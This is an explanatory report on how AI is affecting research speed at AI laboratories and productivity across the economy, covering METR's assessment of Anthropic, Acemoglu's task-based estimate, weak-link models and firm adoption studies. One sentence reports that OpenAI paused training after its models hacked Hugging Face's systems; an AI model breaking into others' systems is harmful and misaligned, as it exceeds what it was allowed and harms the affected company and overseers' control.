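Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks. The estimate in the card for Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7. Both figures appear in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

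METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's version of the Epoch index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

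If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI has made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That speedup is near the top of the range Davidson expected by the time AI could readily do a fifth of the world's cognitive work. It is the best evidence so far that AI can speed up a laboratory's research while most other firms are still at an early stage with AI.

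The evidence has serious weaknesses. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Part of Anthropic's gain may therefore be catching up with competitors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is clear only if one includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

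Outsiders also cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The redactions cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion.

Staff opinions are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people answered quickly and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In an earlier METR survey of technical workers (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

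### Reorganization costs in the laboratories

AI laboratories have to reorganize too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of the code. The claims handler's ten-minute review similarly limits how many claims an AI can speed up.

Coordination takes time as well. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to give instructions, feedback or approval. If people always replied at once, the same agents could in principle do up to five times as much work in the same time. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Some of this work will create intangible capital, such as instructions that staff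 can reuse, but much of it is the ongoing work of managing agents.

These costs have not stopped Anthropic from changing quickly. Claude's share of tasks at the "leads" level rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, whereas large firms needed five to seven years to get the full benefit of computers. Part of that rise came from better models, so it does not measure how fast Anthropic reorganized. Anthropic also has unusually skilled staff and work that already exists as text and code, so few other firms could match its pace.

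Computing power for experiments may be harder to find than reviewers. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. An AI that suggests ten times as many ideas doesn't make research ten times as fast if the company can test only twice as many. Economists have tried to measure how well extra researchers can substitute for experimental compute, but the results are inconclusive.

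AI workers also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Serving customers takes chips too, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

Laboratories may face little regulation, but safety problems can also give them reason to slow down or interrupt their work. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

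### What laboratories need from the wider economy

An AI laboratory can automate its research without help from industries such as insurance, but it still needs outside money and chips. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. According to an older estimate that Davidson cites, computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. Together, these rates imply that the cost of a leading training run rises about 3.4-fold a year. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and investors cover much of the spending.

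If revenue growth fell to 1.5-fold a year while training costs kept rising at the old rate, after three years a leading training run would cost 39 times as much and revenue would be only 3.4 times as high. Investors might still fund such runs if they expected very large profits later, so slow adoption would hold back AI research mainly by making them doubt those profits. That could happen well before it is clear whether AI has raised productivity across the economy.

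Money also cannot buy chips and electricity immediately. New chip factories take years to build, and developers need power and permission for their data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. AI may design a better chip in a day, but people still have to build the factory, at least until robots can do it.

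A few laboratories can increase their use of AI chips faster than the total supply grows, because they do not yet use most of the world's chips. Davidson's fastest takeoffs rely on developers spending heavily to use a larger share of existing chips for training. This works only once, and other customers would have to give up the chips.

Better algorithms could make up for some of the missing chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. If training compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.4 times as fast to maintain that rate. An acceleration of that size is plausible given METR's findings, but those come from a period when computing power was still growing.

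It may be impossible to separate progress in algorithms from growth in training runs. In research that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some advances may help only developers who keep building larger models. If so, a shortage of chips or money would also reduce what automated research can achieve. But researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large runs because they expected to have more chips, and they might find ones that work for smaller runs if chips were scarce.

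Hospitals and insurers that are slow to change could also delay some capabilities directly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could become extremely good at writing training code, where a computer can check the result, while improving much less at handling a disputed injury claim.

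Developers may need data from real use to improve AI at such work, and they get little of that data while few firms use AI this way. The economists also describe how narrow progress could overcome this shortage. An AI that is very good at research might discover how models can learn from far fewer examples, and developers could then build models that learn other work quickly.

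## The case that AI's gains are small rather than late

Some economists expect AI's gains to be modest even after firms have finished reorganizing, because they think it helps with only a limited part of what people produce. Faster research in a few AI laboratories does little for national output if other industries gain little from the results.

*From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion piece from Oxford in the Korea Times, puts manufacturing, law and banking at roughly 20% of the American and British economies. Doubling productivity in all three would therefore raise total output by only about 20%, while elderly care, construction and hospitality would change little.

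But a 20% gain over ten years would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, nearly doubling the current American rate of about 2%. The case for small gains therefore rests on more careful estimates, and the best known are by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from a result called Hulten's theorem. Suppose a task accounts for 4% of the economy's costs and AI makes it 25% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 1% fewer resources (0.04 × 0.25), so TFP rises by about 1%. A forecast therefore needs only the share of tasks that AI affects and the average saving on each:

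$$\text{TFP gain} = E \times P \times c \times s_L$$

- $E$ is the share of GDP that comes from tasks exposed to AI, meaning tasks it could do or help with.
- $P$ is the share of those tasks for which using AI is profitable.
- $c$ is the average saving in labour costs on those tasks.
- $s_L$ is labour's share of the value of those tasks. It is needed because a saving on labour leaves the cost of offices and equipment unchanged.

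Acemoglu puts $E$ at 20% and $P$ at 23%, so AI affects tasks worth 4.6% of GDP over ten years. Labour costs on those tasks fall by 27%, and labour accounts for 53.5% of their value, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. In an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, the full gain is worth about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade.

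Acemoglu expects AI to affect so few tasks because he thinks it will contribute little to hard ones. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) explains how he distinguishes these from easy tasks. An easy task, such as checking whether the date on an invoice falls within the policy period, has a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. A hard task, such as settling a disputed injury claim, diagnosing a cough or teaching a class, depends on context, and it may be unclear even afterwards whether someone did it well.

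The economist Anton Korinek disagrees. He thinks task difficulty is a continuous scale that AI will keep climbing, so later models will do the tasks that are too hard for today's.

### The same formula with other numbers

In 2024 the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own inputs into the formula and got a gain ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets:

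| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The difference is very large because three moderate disagreements multiply together. Replacing only Acemoglu's exposure figure with theirs would raise his estimate to 2.0% over the decade. Changing only the profitable share would raise it to 1.4%, and changing only the cost saving would raise it to 1.0%. Other forecasters have used the same method. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses newer studies and a wider range of affected occupations, and Korinek and his co-authors have published scenarios for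 2030 that range from 0.12 to 2.10 points a year.

Acemoglu's estimate that AI is profitable for 23% of exposed tasks is compatible with gains that are small and with gains that are late. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) distinguishes two costs that determine whether AI is worth using. One is the fee for running the model, and the other is the fixed cost of connecting it to a firm's own systems and processes, which economists can hardly observe. If AI is unprofitable for the other 77% of exposed tasks because it does them badly and always will, the gains are small. If it is unprofitable because firms have not yet paid the fixed cost, many of the gains may come after Acemoglu's ten-year period.

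The formula also gives a one-time rise in the level of productivity. Baily, Byrne and colleagues point out that how much this adds to yearly growth depends on how long the rise takes. A large gain can therefore look small in the yearly figures if it comes slowly enough. Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% rise adds nearly 0.7 percentage points a year if it takes ten years, but only about 0.2 if it takes thirty.

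*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the formula counts savings on existing tasks but leaves out the most important ways AI could raise growth, such as faster research. The critic thinks that even a moderate shift towards research that relies on computing could double productivity growth. This is a fair objection to treating 0.66% as an estimate of everything AI might do. The formula misses progress in algorithms at Anthropic, for example. Evidence of faster research outside AI was still thin in May 2026, when AI Frontiers noted that American patents per researcher showed no upturn and that drug approvals were taking as long as before.

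### Weak links

Hulten's theorem works well for small changes, but when a task becomes much cheaper, its share of total costs falls and further improvements to it matter less. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a growth model around this effect. They call tasks weak links because, as in Davidson's model, the scarcest ones hold back everything else.

A simplified version shows how strong the effect can be. Let AI make a group of tasks $m$ times cheaper, and let $a$ be the share of all costs that those tasks account for at the start. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, output is multiplied by

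$$\frac{1}{\left(1-a+a/\sqrt{m}\right)^2}$$

With $a$ at 20%, halving the cost of the tasks raises output by 13%, and cutting it by 90% raises output by 34%. If the tasks cost nothing, output would rise by 56%, and AI could raise it further only by taking over new tasks.

Jones and Tonetti first apply their model to American history and find that machines have improved at their tasks at least five percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. A firm switches a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. With a five-point annual advantage, though, the machine would do the task about 40% more cheaply than the worker after ten years. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, there would have been almost no TFP growth between then and 2023.

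They then simulate the future, with AI also automating part of the research that produces new ideas. Growth speeds up for at least 75 years and eventually reaches 5% a year or more. But output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. Output per person over the next 75 years looks much the same under all three of their assumptions about the long run. In one, machines end up doing everything and growth becomes explosive. In another, people always keep a small set of tasks, and growth falls back to the slow rate at which people get better at them. The third lies in between.

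This supports slow gains more than small ones, since only one of the three assumptions leads to a permanent limit on growth. The simulation also takes its pace of automation from the past. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument for explosive growth also has scarce tasks holding back output, but it assumes that AI automates nearly everything within a few decades. Weak links slow growth much less if automation is fast than if it is slow. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated. They expect to improve this step and warn that the results could change.

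The J-curve model predicts that measured growth will rise once firms have built up their hidden assets. If weak links put a ceiling on the gains, AI raises output for a while and growth then falls back, even at firms that have reorganized well. Reorganizing can also raise the ceiling, as when an insurer redesigns its claims process so that AI can take over more of the work.

Whole industries can act as weak links too. If AI makes software and finance cheaper but barely affects health care and education, spending and employment shift toward the industries that have not improved. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

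### American productivity to late 2026

Syverson (2026), one of the three economists behind the J-curve model, reports that US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. If the faster rate continued for ten years, GDP per person would be 7% higher than at the old rate. Recent growth is still well below that of the computer boom of 1995–2004.

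Trading Economics' *US Q3 Productivity Growth Confirmed at 2-Year High* puts official productivity growth, as of March 2026, at 3.0% for 2024 and 2.2% for 2025. The 2025 figure falls between Brynjolfsson's estimate of 2.7% and the Economist's 1.9%. These may differ partly because of the choice of measure, since productivity in the last quarter of 2025 was 2.8% higher than a year before. The most recent annual figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, is lower, at 2.1% for the year to the third quarter of 2026.

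Figures for single quarters are much less reliable. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity grew at an annualized rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, as output rose 3.7% and hours worked rose only 0.1%. Three weeks later the Commerce Department raised its estimate of GDP growth for that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026), so the productivity figure will probably rise as well. Annual figures also change. Productivity growth in 2024 was 2.7% when Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reported it, and 3.0% a year later.

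That 0.3-point revision is about four times the yearly gain Acemoglu predicts, so national statistics cannot show whether he is right, though a few years of data could rule out much larger effects. A gain as large as Aghion and Bunel expect would be visible. It is the same size as the acceleration from 1.5% to 2.2%, but AI probably did not cause most of that acceleration.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper from November, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that the pickup in productivity growth mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Syverson reads the timing similarly, since productivity accelerated when AI investment was still tiny relative to the economy, and at about the same time as Americans began changing jobs and starting businesses more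 often after the pandemic.

None of these economists concludes that AI's gains will stay small. Carollo and colleagues think large, lasting effects are likely and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) likewise treats the minimal effect to date as expected while adoption is low.

### Who reads the pickup as the J-curve's rise

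Brynjolfsson is the main economist who attributes the recent acceleration in productivity to AI. He relies largely on its size, putting growth in 2025 at almost double the ten-year average. The third quarter of 2026 fits his reading, because firms produced much more with almost no additional hours. Marketplace describes his $400 bet with the economist Robert Gordon on how fast productivity will grow this decade. Winning it would not show that AI was the cause, because faster growth for any other reason would count equally.

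Syverson is more cautious and thinks it is too early to say where the United States is on the J-curve. He points out that by 2025 AI-related investment had become large enough to stand out in national statistics and that businesses were adopting AI faster. AI could therefore be contributing now even if something else started the acceleration, and this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts. He also warns that slow measured growth would not prove that AI has failed, because earlier technologies could cause growth to be understated for well over a decade.

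Better evidence comes from what firms are doing and which industries are gaining.

### Telling late from small

If AI's gains are late, firms should be spending more each year on training, data and new processes. Official statistics cannot confirm this. The American national accounts have no line for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, had to estimate its effect indirectly. Their baseline model suggests that AI raises productivity and saves on inputs, though they add a caveat from a second model.

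The investment that appears in the national accounts is mostly unsuitable for testing the J-curve, because statisticians already count it as output and so it doesn't produce a dip. Soto and colleagues find that software, computers and data centres contributed noticeably to GDP growth from 2025 to early 2026, although imports of equipment cancelled much of the effect in some quarters. The surveys they cite suggest that firms' use of AI is still shallow, even where many firms report using it. If so, most firms may have barely begun the hidden investment that the J-curve describes, and the weak figures would reflect a continuing lag in adoption rather than a limit on AI's gains or a J-curve dip.

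A widening productivity gap between industries that use AI heavily and those that do not would be evidence of real gains. Soto and colleagues sorted American industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. The most exposed group, which includes finance and information, has the fastest productivity growth, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady.

To test this while allowing for such differences, Syverson calculated how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth changed between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025, then compared that change with the share of the sector's firms using AI. Sectors with more AI use tended to improve more, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail weakened it most, because productivity growth there rose sharply with little AI use. Without retail the link is more than twice as strong, but Syverson acknowledges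 that dropping an inconvenient sector is statistically risky.

Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City find a similar pattern in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*. A small set of industries produced most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Industries with more AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but adoption explains little of the overall pickup. These studies are some evidence that AI is already raising productivity in places, but they provide almost no evidence of how large the gains will become.

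An AI Frontiers article suggests that comparing wages across occupations could show whether AI is moving beyond easy tasks. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and teachers' pay does not, Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks still holds. If pay gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining could explain, AI is reaching the hard tasks too. In May 2026 the gaps were not narrowing, and the article judged that the evidence favoured the sceptics for the time being, though it noted that forecasts of explosive growth were not forecasts for 2026.

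The most direct comparison is between firms that reorganized early and those that have not. Sector averages obscure this difference because they combine, for example, an insurer that has rebuilt its claims process with others that have only bought chatbots. If the early firms' lead keeps growing, gains elsewhere are probably late, but if it stops at a few percent, they are probably small.

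## What happens to firms that adopt AI

If adopting AI carries a transition cost, firms that adopt it should fall behind similar firms at first and overtake them later. In the most detailed test of this, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to survey American factories about AI and linked the answers to production records. They found that AI lowered productivity in the short run and that early adopters grew faster afterwards. Brynjolfsson, one of the four researchers, helped develop the J-curve model.

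The surveys cover 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT. AI in these factories meant software that learns from data to predict or recognize something, such as a camera system that spots defective parts or a program that forecasts when a machine will need repair. Fitting such a system into a production line is probably harder than giving office staff a chatbot, so the results are a better guide to uses of AI that are hard to adopt than to easy ones.

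The 2021 data cover about 28,500 plants. Weighted to represent all American factories, 22.8% used AI in some way. The share falls to 12.6% if only specific technologies such as machine vision are counted, which excludes plants that reported AI only in a business function such as sales forecasting. Estimates of adoption can therefore differ by a factor of almost two depending on how a survey words its questions. Even by the broader measure, AI covered only about 8% of production. A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI use was associated with recent digital infrastructure such as cloud computing rather than with older in-house systems.

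### The size of the initial loss

The researchers turned the survey answers into an index of how much AI each plant used. They report effects for a one-standard-deviation increase in the index. A standard deviation measures how far plants typically are from the average.

In the simplest comparison, plants produced about 10% more for each additional standard deviation of AI. Plants with more AI were also larger and in different industries, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for these differences. When they also controlled for machinery and other capital, each additional standard deviation of AI was associated with 1.3% lower TFP.

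Comparisons like this can miss hidden differences between plants, so the team also used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects a plant's productivity only by changing how much AI it uses. They chose whether the plant's manager had named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI. Plants without that barrier used 0.083 standard deviations more AI and produced about 6% less per worker. If AI is the only reason for the 6%, using a full standard deviation more AI reduces output per worker by about twelve times as much (in logarithms). The same method gives a 44% loss of TFP.

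That number describes plants that used AI only because they happened to have the expertise, about 3% of the sample, so it should not be applied to the typical firm. These plants were 60% less likely than the average plant to be highly digitalized, so their AI probably had little good data to learn from. The margin of error is also wide, from a loss of about 13% to one of about 65%. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* gives a loss of around 60 percentage points, based on an earlier version of the research.

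The estimate may be wrong even for those plants. The method multiplies differences in productivity by twelve, so a 1% difference unrelated to AI would appear as an effect of about 12%. The shares of managers naming each barrier add up to almost exactly 100%, which suggests that each manager picked only one. In that case, the plants "without" an expertise problem are mostly plants whose managers blamed cost or saw no use for AI. If plants that are short of money are less productive anyway, that difference would appear as an effect of AI.

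McElheran and colleagues checked for problems of this kind by looking at workshops that make one-off products and firms with a single plant, where expertise made no clear difference to AI use. If something other than AI were causing the productivity gap, the gap should have appeared there too. The gaps in these groups were only 1% to 2%, which is reassuring, but the margins of error are wide enough to include the original 6%.

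The third method compared each of about 55,000 firms with itself between 2012 and 2017, assuming that hardly any used AI in 2012. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 2.6% lower sales and about 2% lower productivity. Errors in measuring AI use tend to shrink estimates of this type, so the true losses may be larger.

Two methods with different weaknesses thus put the loss for an ordinary adopter at 1% to 2%. Badly prepared plants probably lost much more, though how much is very uncertain. One remaining worry about the 1.3% figure is that plants that were less productive in 2019 were, if anything, more likely to be using AI in 2021. The researchers take this as a sign that they have not simply picked out successful plants, but it could also mean that struggling plants turned to AI.

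### Why the loss looks real

McElheran and colleagues think most of the factories' loss was real, unlike the dip in the J-curve model, which is a measurement error. Using the instrumental variable, they estimated that AI raised the value of half-finished goods by $2.9 million per plant, increased the number of industrial robots by about half and cut employment by about 43%. The sizes of these effects are as uncertain as the 44% estimate, but their directions are more believable.

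Half-finished goods pile up when one step in a process speeds up or becomes unreliable and the next has not adjusted. At an insurer, the equivalent would be a queue of claims between its software and its adjusters. Many American factories had spent years reducing their stocks of half-finished goods under "lean" production, in which low stocks expose problems quickly and workers fix them on the spot. A system built on forecasts fits badly with this approach.

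Plants at least 25 years old suffered nearly all of the damage. The instrumental-variable estimate for them is a 68% loss of TFP per standard deviation, while younger plants had no detectable loss. After adopting AI, the older plants dropped management practices that had worked. Shop-floor workers, for example, reviewed performance figures less often, and fewer of them knew the production targets. Using earlier estimates of what such practices are worth, the researchers concluded that dropping them explains about half of the older plants' loss. The abstract of the April 2025 version, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), gives the share as one-third.

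Adopting AI can destroy intangible capital as well as require more of it. For example, an insurer's experienced adjusters might stop discussing difficult cases once software sorts the claims, and the insurer might notice only later how much they had learned from each other.

Some of the measured loss could still be hidden investment, such as the hours staff spent learning the new system. The loss to the whole company may also be smaller than the loss to the plant. In firms with several plants, AI use at the other plants raised a given plant's output per worker by about 40%, possibly because plants learn from each other's experience.

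### Signs of recovery

Firms with one standard deviation more AI in 2017 had added 0.8% more jobs by 2021 than other firms, while manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. Their sales grew by an additional 0.5% and their sales per worker by an additional 0.3%.

These gains are small compared with the loss. If productivity was about 2% lower in 2017 and caught up by only 0.3% in four years, full recovery at that pace would take more than twenty years. This calculation is only illustrative, because the two figures measure productivity differently and firms may recover faster as they learn. Some firms that adopted AI early in the 2012–2017 period may also have recovered by 2017. But faster growth after 2017 does not show that the average adopter had made up its losses by 2021. McElheran and her co-authors did not know what year each firm adopted AI, so they could not date the bottom of the J-curve.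 Their growth figures also cover only firms that survived, and they warn that the long-term effects could be less favorable.

Young firms did much better. In the 2012–2017 data, the effect of one standard deviation more AI on productivity was roughly

$$0.079 - 0.031 \times \ln(\text{firm age})$$

A five-year-old firm gained about 3%, a 13-year-old firm broke even, a 25-year-old firm lost about 2% and a 50-year-old firm lost about 4%. Firms that focused more on new products and new markets lost about 1% instead of 2.5%, probably because they could spread the cost of the new system over growing sales.

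This only weakly supports the argument that new firms will spread AI faster than old ones change, because a 3% advantage is far too small to let a young manufacturer double its sales every year at its rivals' expense. Growth that fast would require much larger gains from later kinds of AI.

### Generative AI in most firms

Few firms have changed enough for generative AI to cause either a dip or a recovery in productivity. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. More than two-thirds used AI regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

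The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is about twice the gain Acemoglu expects over ten years, though he estimates total factor productivity and the executives' figure is closer to output per worker. Most of them had not yet seen such an effect, so their forecast is better evidence of their plans than of what AI will do.

In the United States, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms used AI shallowly, mainly through subscriptions. They also found a gap between reported productivity gains and results, and think the revenue is probably still to come. The typical firm had hardly increased its capital per worker, unlike firms in earlier waves of technology. In a column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, the researchers say an advantage of asking executives is that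 they can directly identify which changes AI caused. But executives who approved the spending have a reason to see benefits, and few can know what would have happened without AI.

The manufacturers bought robots and changed their production lines, whereas these firms bought subscriptions. A subscription costs little and is easy to cancel, so it causes hardly any dip in productivity, but the firm also has no new way of working that could earn a return.

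*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that labour-force surveys and administrative records show modest effects so far, compared with larger ones in experiments, and attributes the difference mostly to slow adjustment. But the same difference would appear if the experiments picked the tasks that suit AI best, so the comparison can't establish whether the gains are delayed or just small.

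Employees may also keep part of the gain. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed a representative sample of Korean workers and found that 51.8% used generative AI for work. It cut working time by 3.8%, about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, but the time saved was almost unrelated to changes in workers' output. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the saving as leisure on the job. Employers could later turn some of that time into output by reorganizing jobs.

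One study, Kikuchi's *The Innovation Tax* (2026), estimates a large dip from generative AI. Across 809 American financial institutions, return on equity, the profit a bank makes on its shareholders' money, fell by 4.3 percentage points after adoption. The drop was 5.2 points at smaller banks and 1.3 at larger ones. This evidence is weak because Kikuchi counts a bank as an adopter if its official filings mention generative AI, whether or not the bank uses it. He also dates the change from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when rapidly rising interest rates were affecting some banks much more than others.

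### Use is growing fast among the leaders

Some firms are moving beyond light use. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), all employees or paid contractors of OpenAI, studied the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organizations. The amount of text the product generated for customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew almost fourfold among organizations that had joined by June 2025, so about half of the total growth came from existing customers using it more.

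Chatterji and colleagues then looked at 1,764 organizations six months after each had signed up. People in all kinds of jobs used the product, mostly for writing, communication and summarizing information, and junior staff used it more than senior staff. Use was spread over many tasks rather than concentrated in one workflow, as one would expect if individuals were finding their own uses and firms had not yet redesigned their processes. The data do not show whether this made the organizations more productive.

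American public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more valuable than those that did not, and they spent more on research and on sales and administration. They probably had more intangible capital before they bought it, so anyone who simply compared the two groups' profits in 2028 would mistake the effect of that earlier capital for an effect of AI.

### Software teams

Software companies have gone furthest in reorganizing around generative AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, Hao He and his co-authors followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests (sets of code changes that colleagues had reviewed and accepted) per engineer.

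The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after first using AI, and controlled for trends that affected everyone by using colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with use. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. Output did not dip at first, at least by this measure.

Most companies would probably need more than ten months. This one put no limit on AI spending and encouraged experiments, and He et al. treat their results as an upper bound. The developers who adopted AI first were already far more productive than the rest, so the researchers did not compare the two groups directly. They also could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models, since major releases came out in November 2025 and February 2026. When they used stricter controls for the calendar month, the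 gain was 1.5-fold rather than twofold.

The company's extra speed put pressure on code review. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review soon covered more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The number of changes the company later had to undo stayed flat, so there is no sign of worse quality yet. The gains were largest in code projects started since 2022 and almost absent in older ones, which resembles the difference between young and old factories.

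Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of such gains reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, produced:

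| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases to users | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work needed at each later stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that work. The earlier example of weak links used 0.5, and using 0.25 instead would lower its limit on gains from 56% to about 35%.

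Even the 30% increase in releases may overstate the benefit. Across four large app stores, the number of new apps rose after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. People may need time to discover the additional apps, or those apps may not be very good. The data exclude software that companies write for internal use, where an insurer would expect most of its gain.

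Experiments in online retail had better results. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomized trials on millions of users and products at one large retail platform. Generative AI raised sales in most of the workflows where the company tried it, by up to 16.3%, and had no detectable effect in the others. Product returns and customer ratings did not get worse. Random assignment rules out the selection problem that affects nearly all the other evidence here. But the company added AI to processes that were already digital, and the sales figures leave out the cost of building and running the tools.

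Randomized trials of AI's effect on software developers are becoming harder to run. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) tried to update the result and concluded that the new data were unreliable, because more developers refused to take part if it meant doing some tasks without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the trial understate AI's benefits. Lower pay for participants and the difficulty of timing people who run several AI agents at once also distorted the results. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than they had before.

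### How long the dip could last

Where a company adds AI to a digital process and changes little else, there may be no dip, as in the retail trials. A software company with every advantage took about ten months to double a measure of activity. Such a gain would probably take longer to appear in profits, because more code does not bring in money until customers use the software.

Established factories may take much longer to recover. By 2021, firms that adopted AI between 2012 and 2017 had used it for four to nine years and were growing faster than other firms, but the average adopter may not have recovered its earlier losses. Large firms needed five to seven years to get the full return on their computers, which is within that range.

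An established firm that rebuilds a core process around AI could therefore plausibly need from about two years to nine or more to come out ahead. The lower figure is rough and assumes that an ordinary firm takes about twice as long as the software company did. Generative AI has been available for only about four years, and few firms have used it intensively for more than one, so there are no data yet that could lower the upper figure. Some firms will never come out ahead, and the factory growth figures leave out those that closed.

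## Whether AI can learn what firms have never written down

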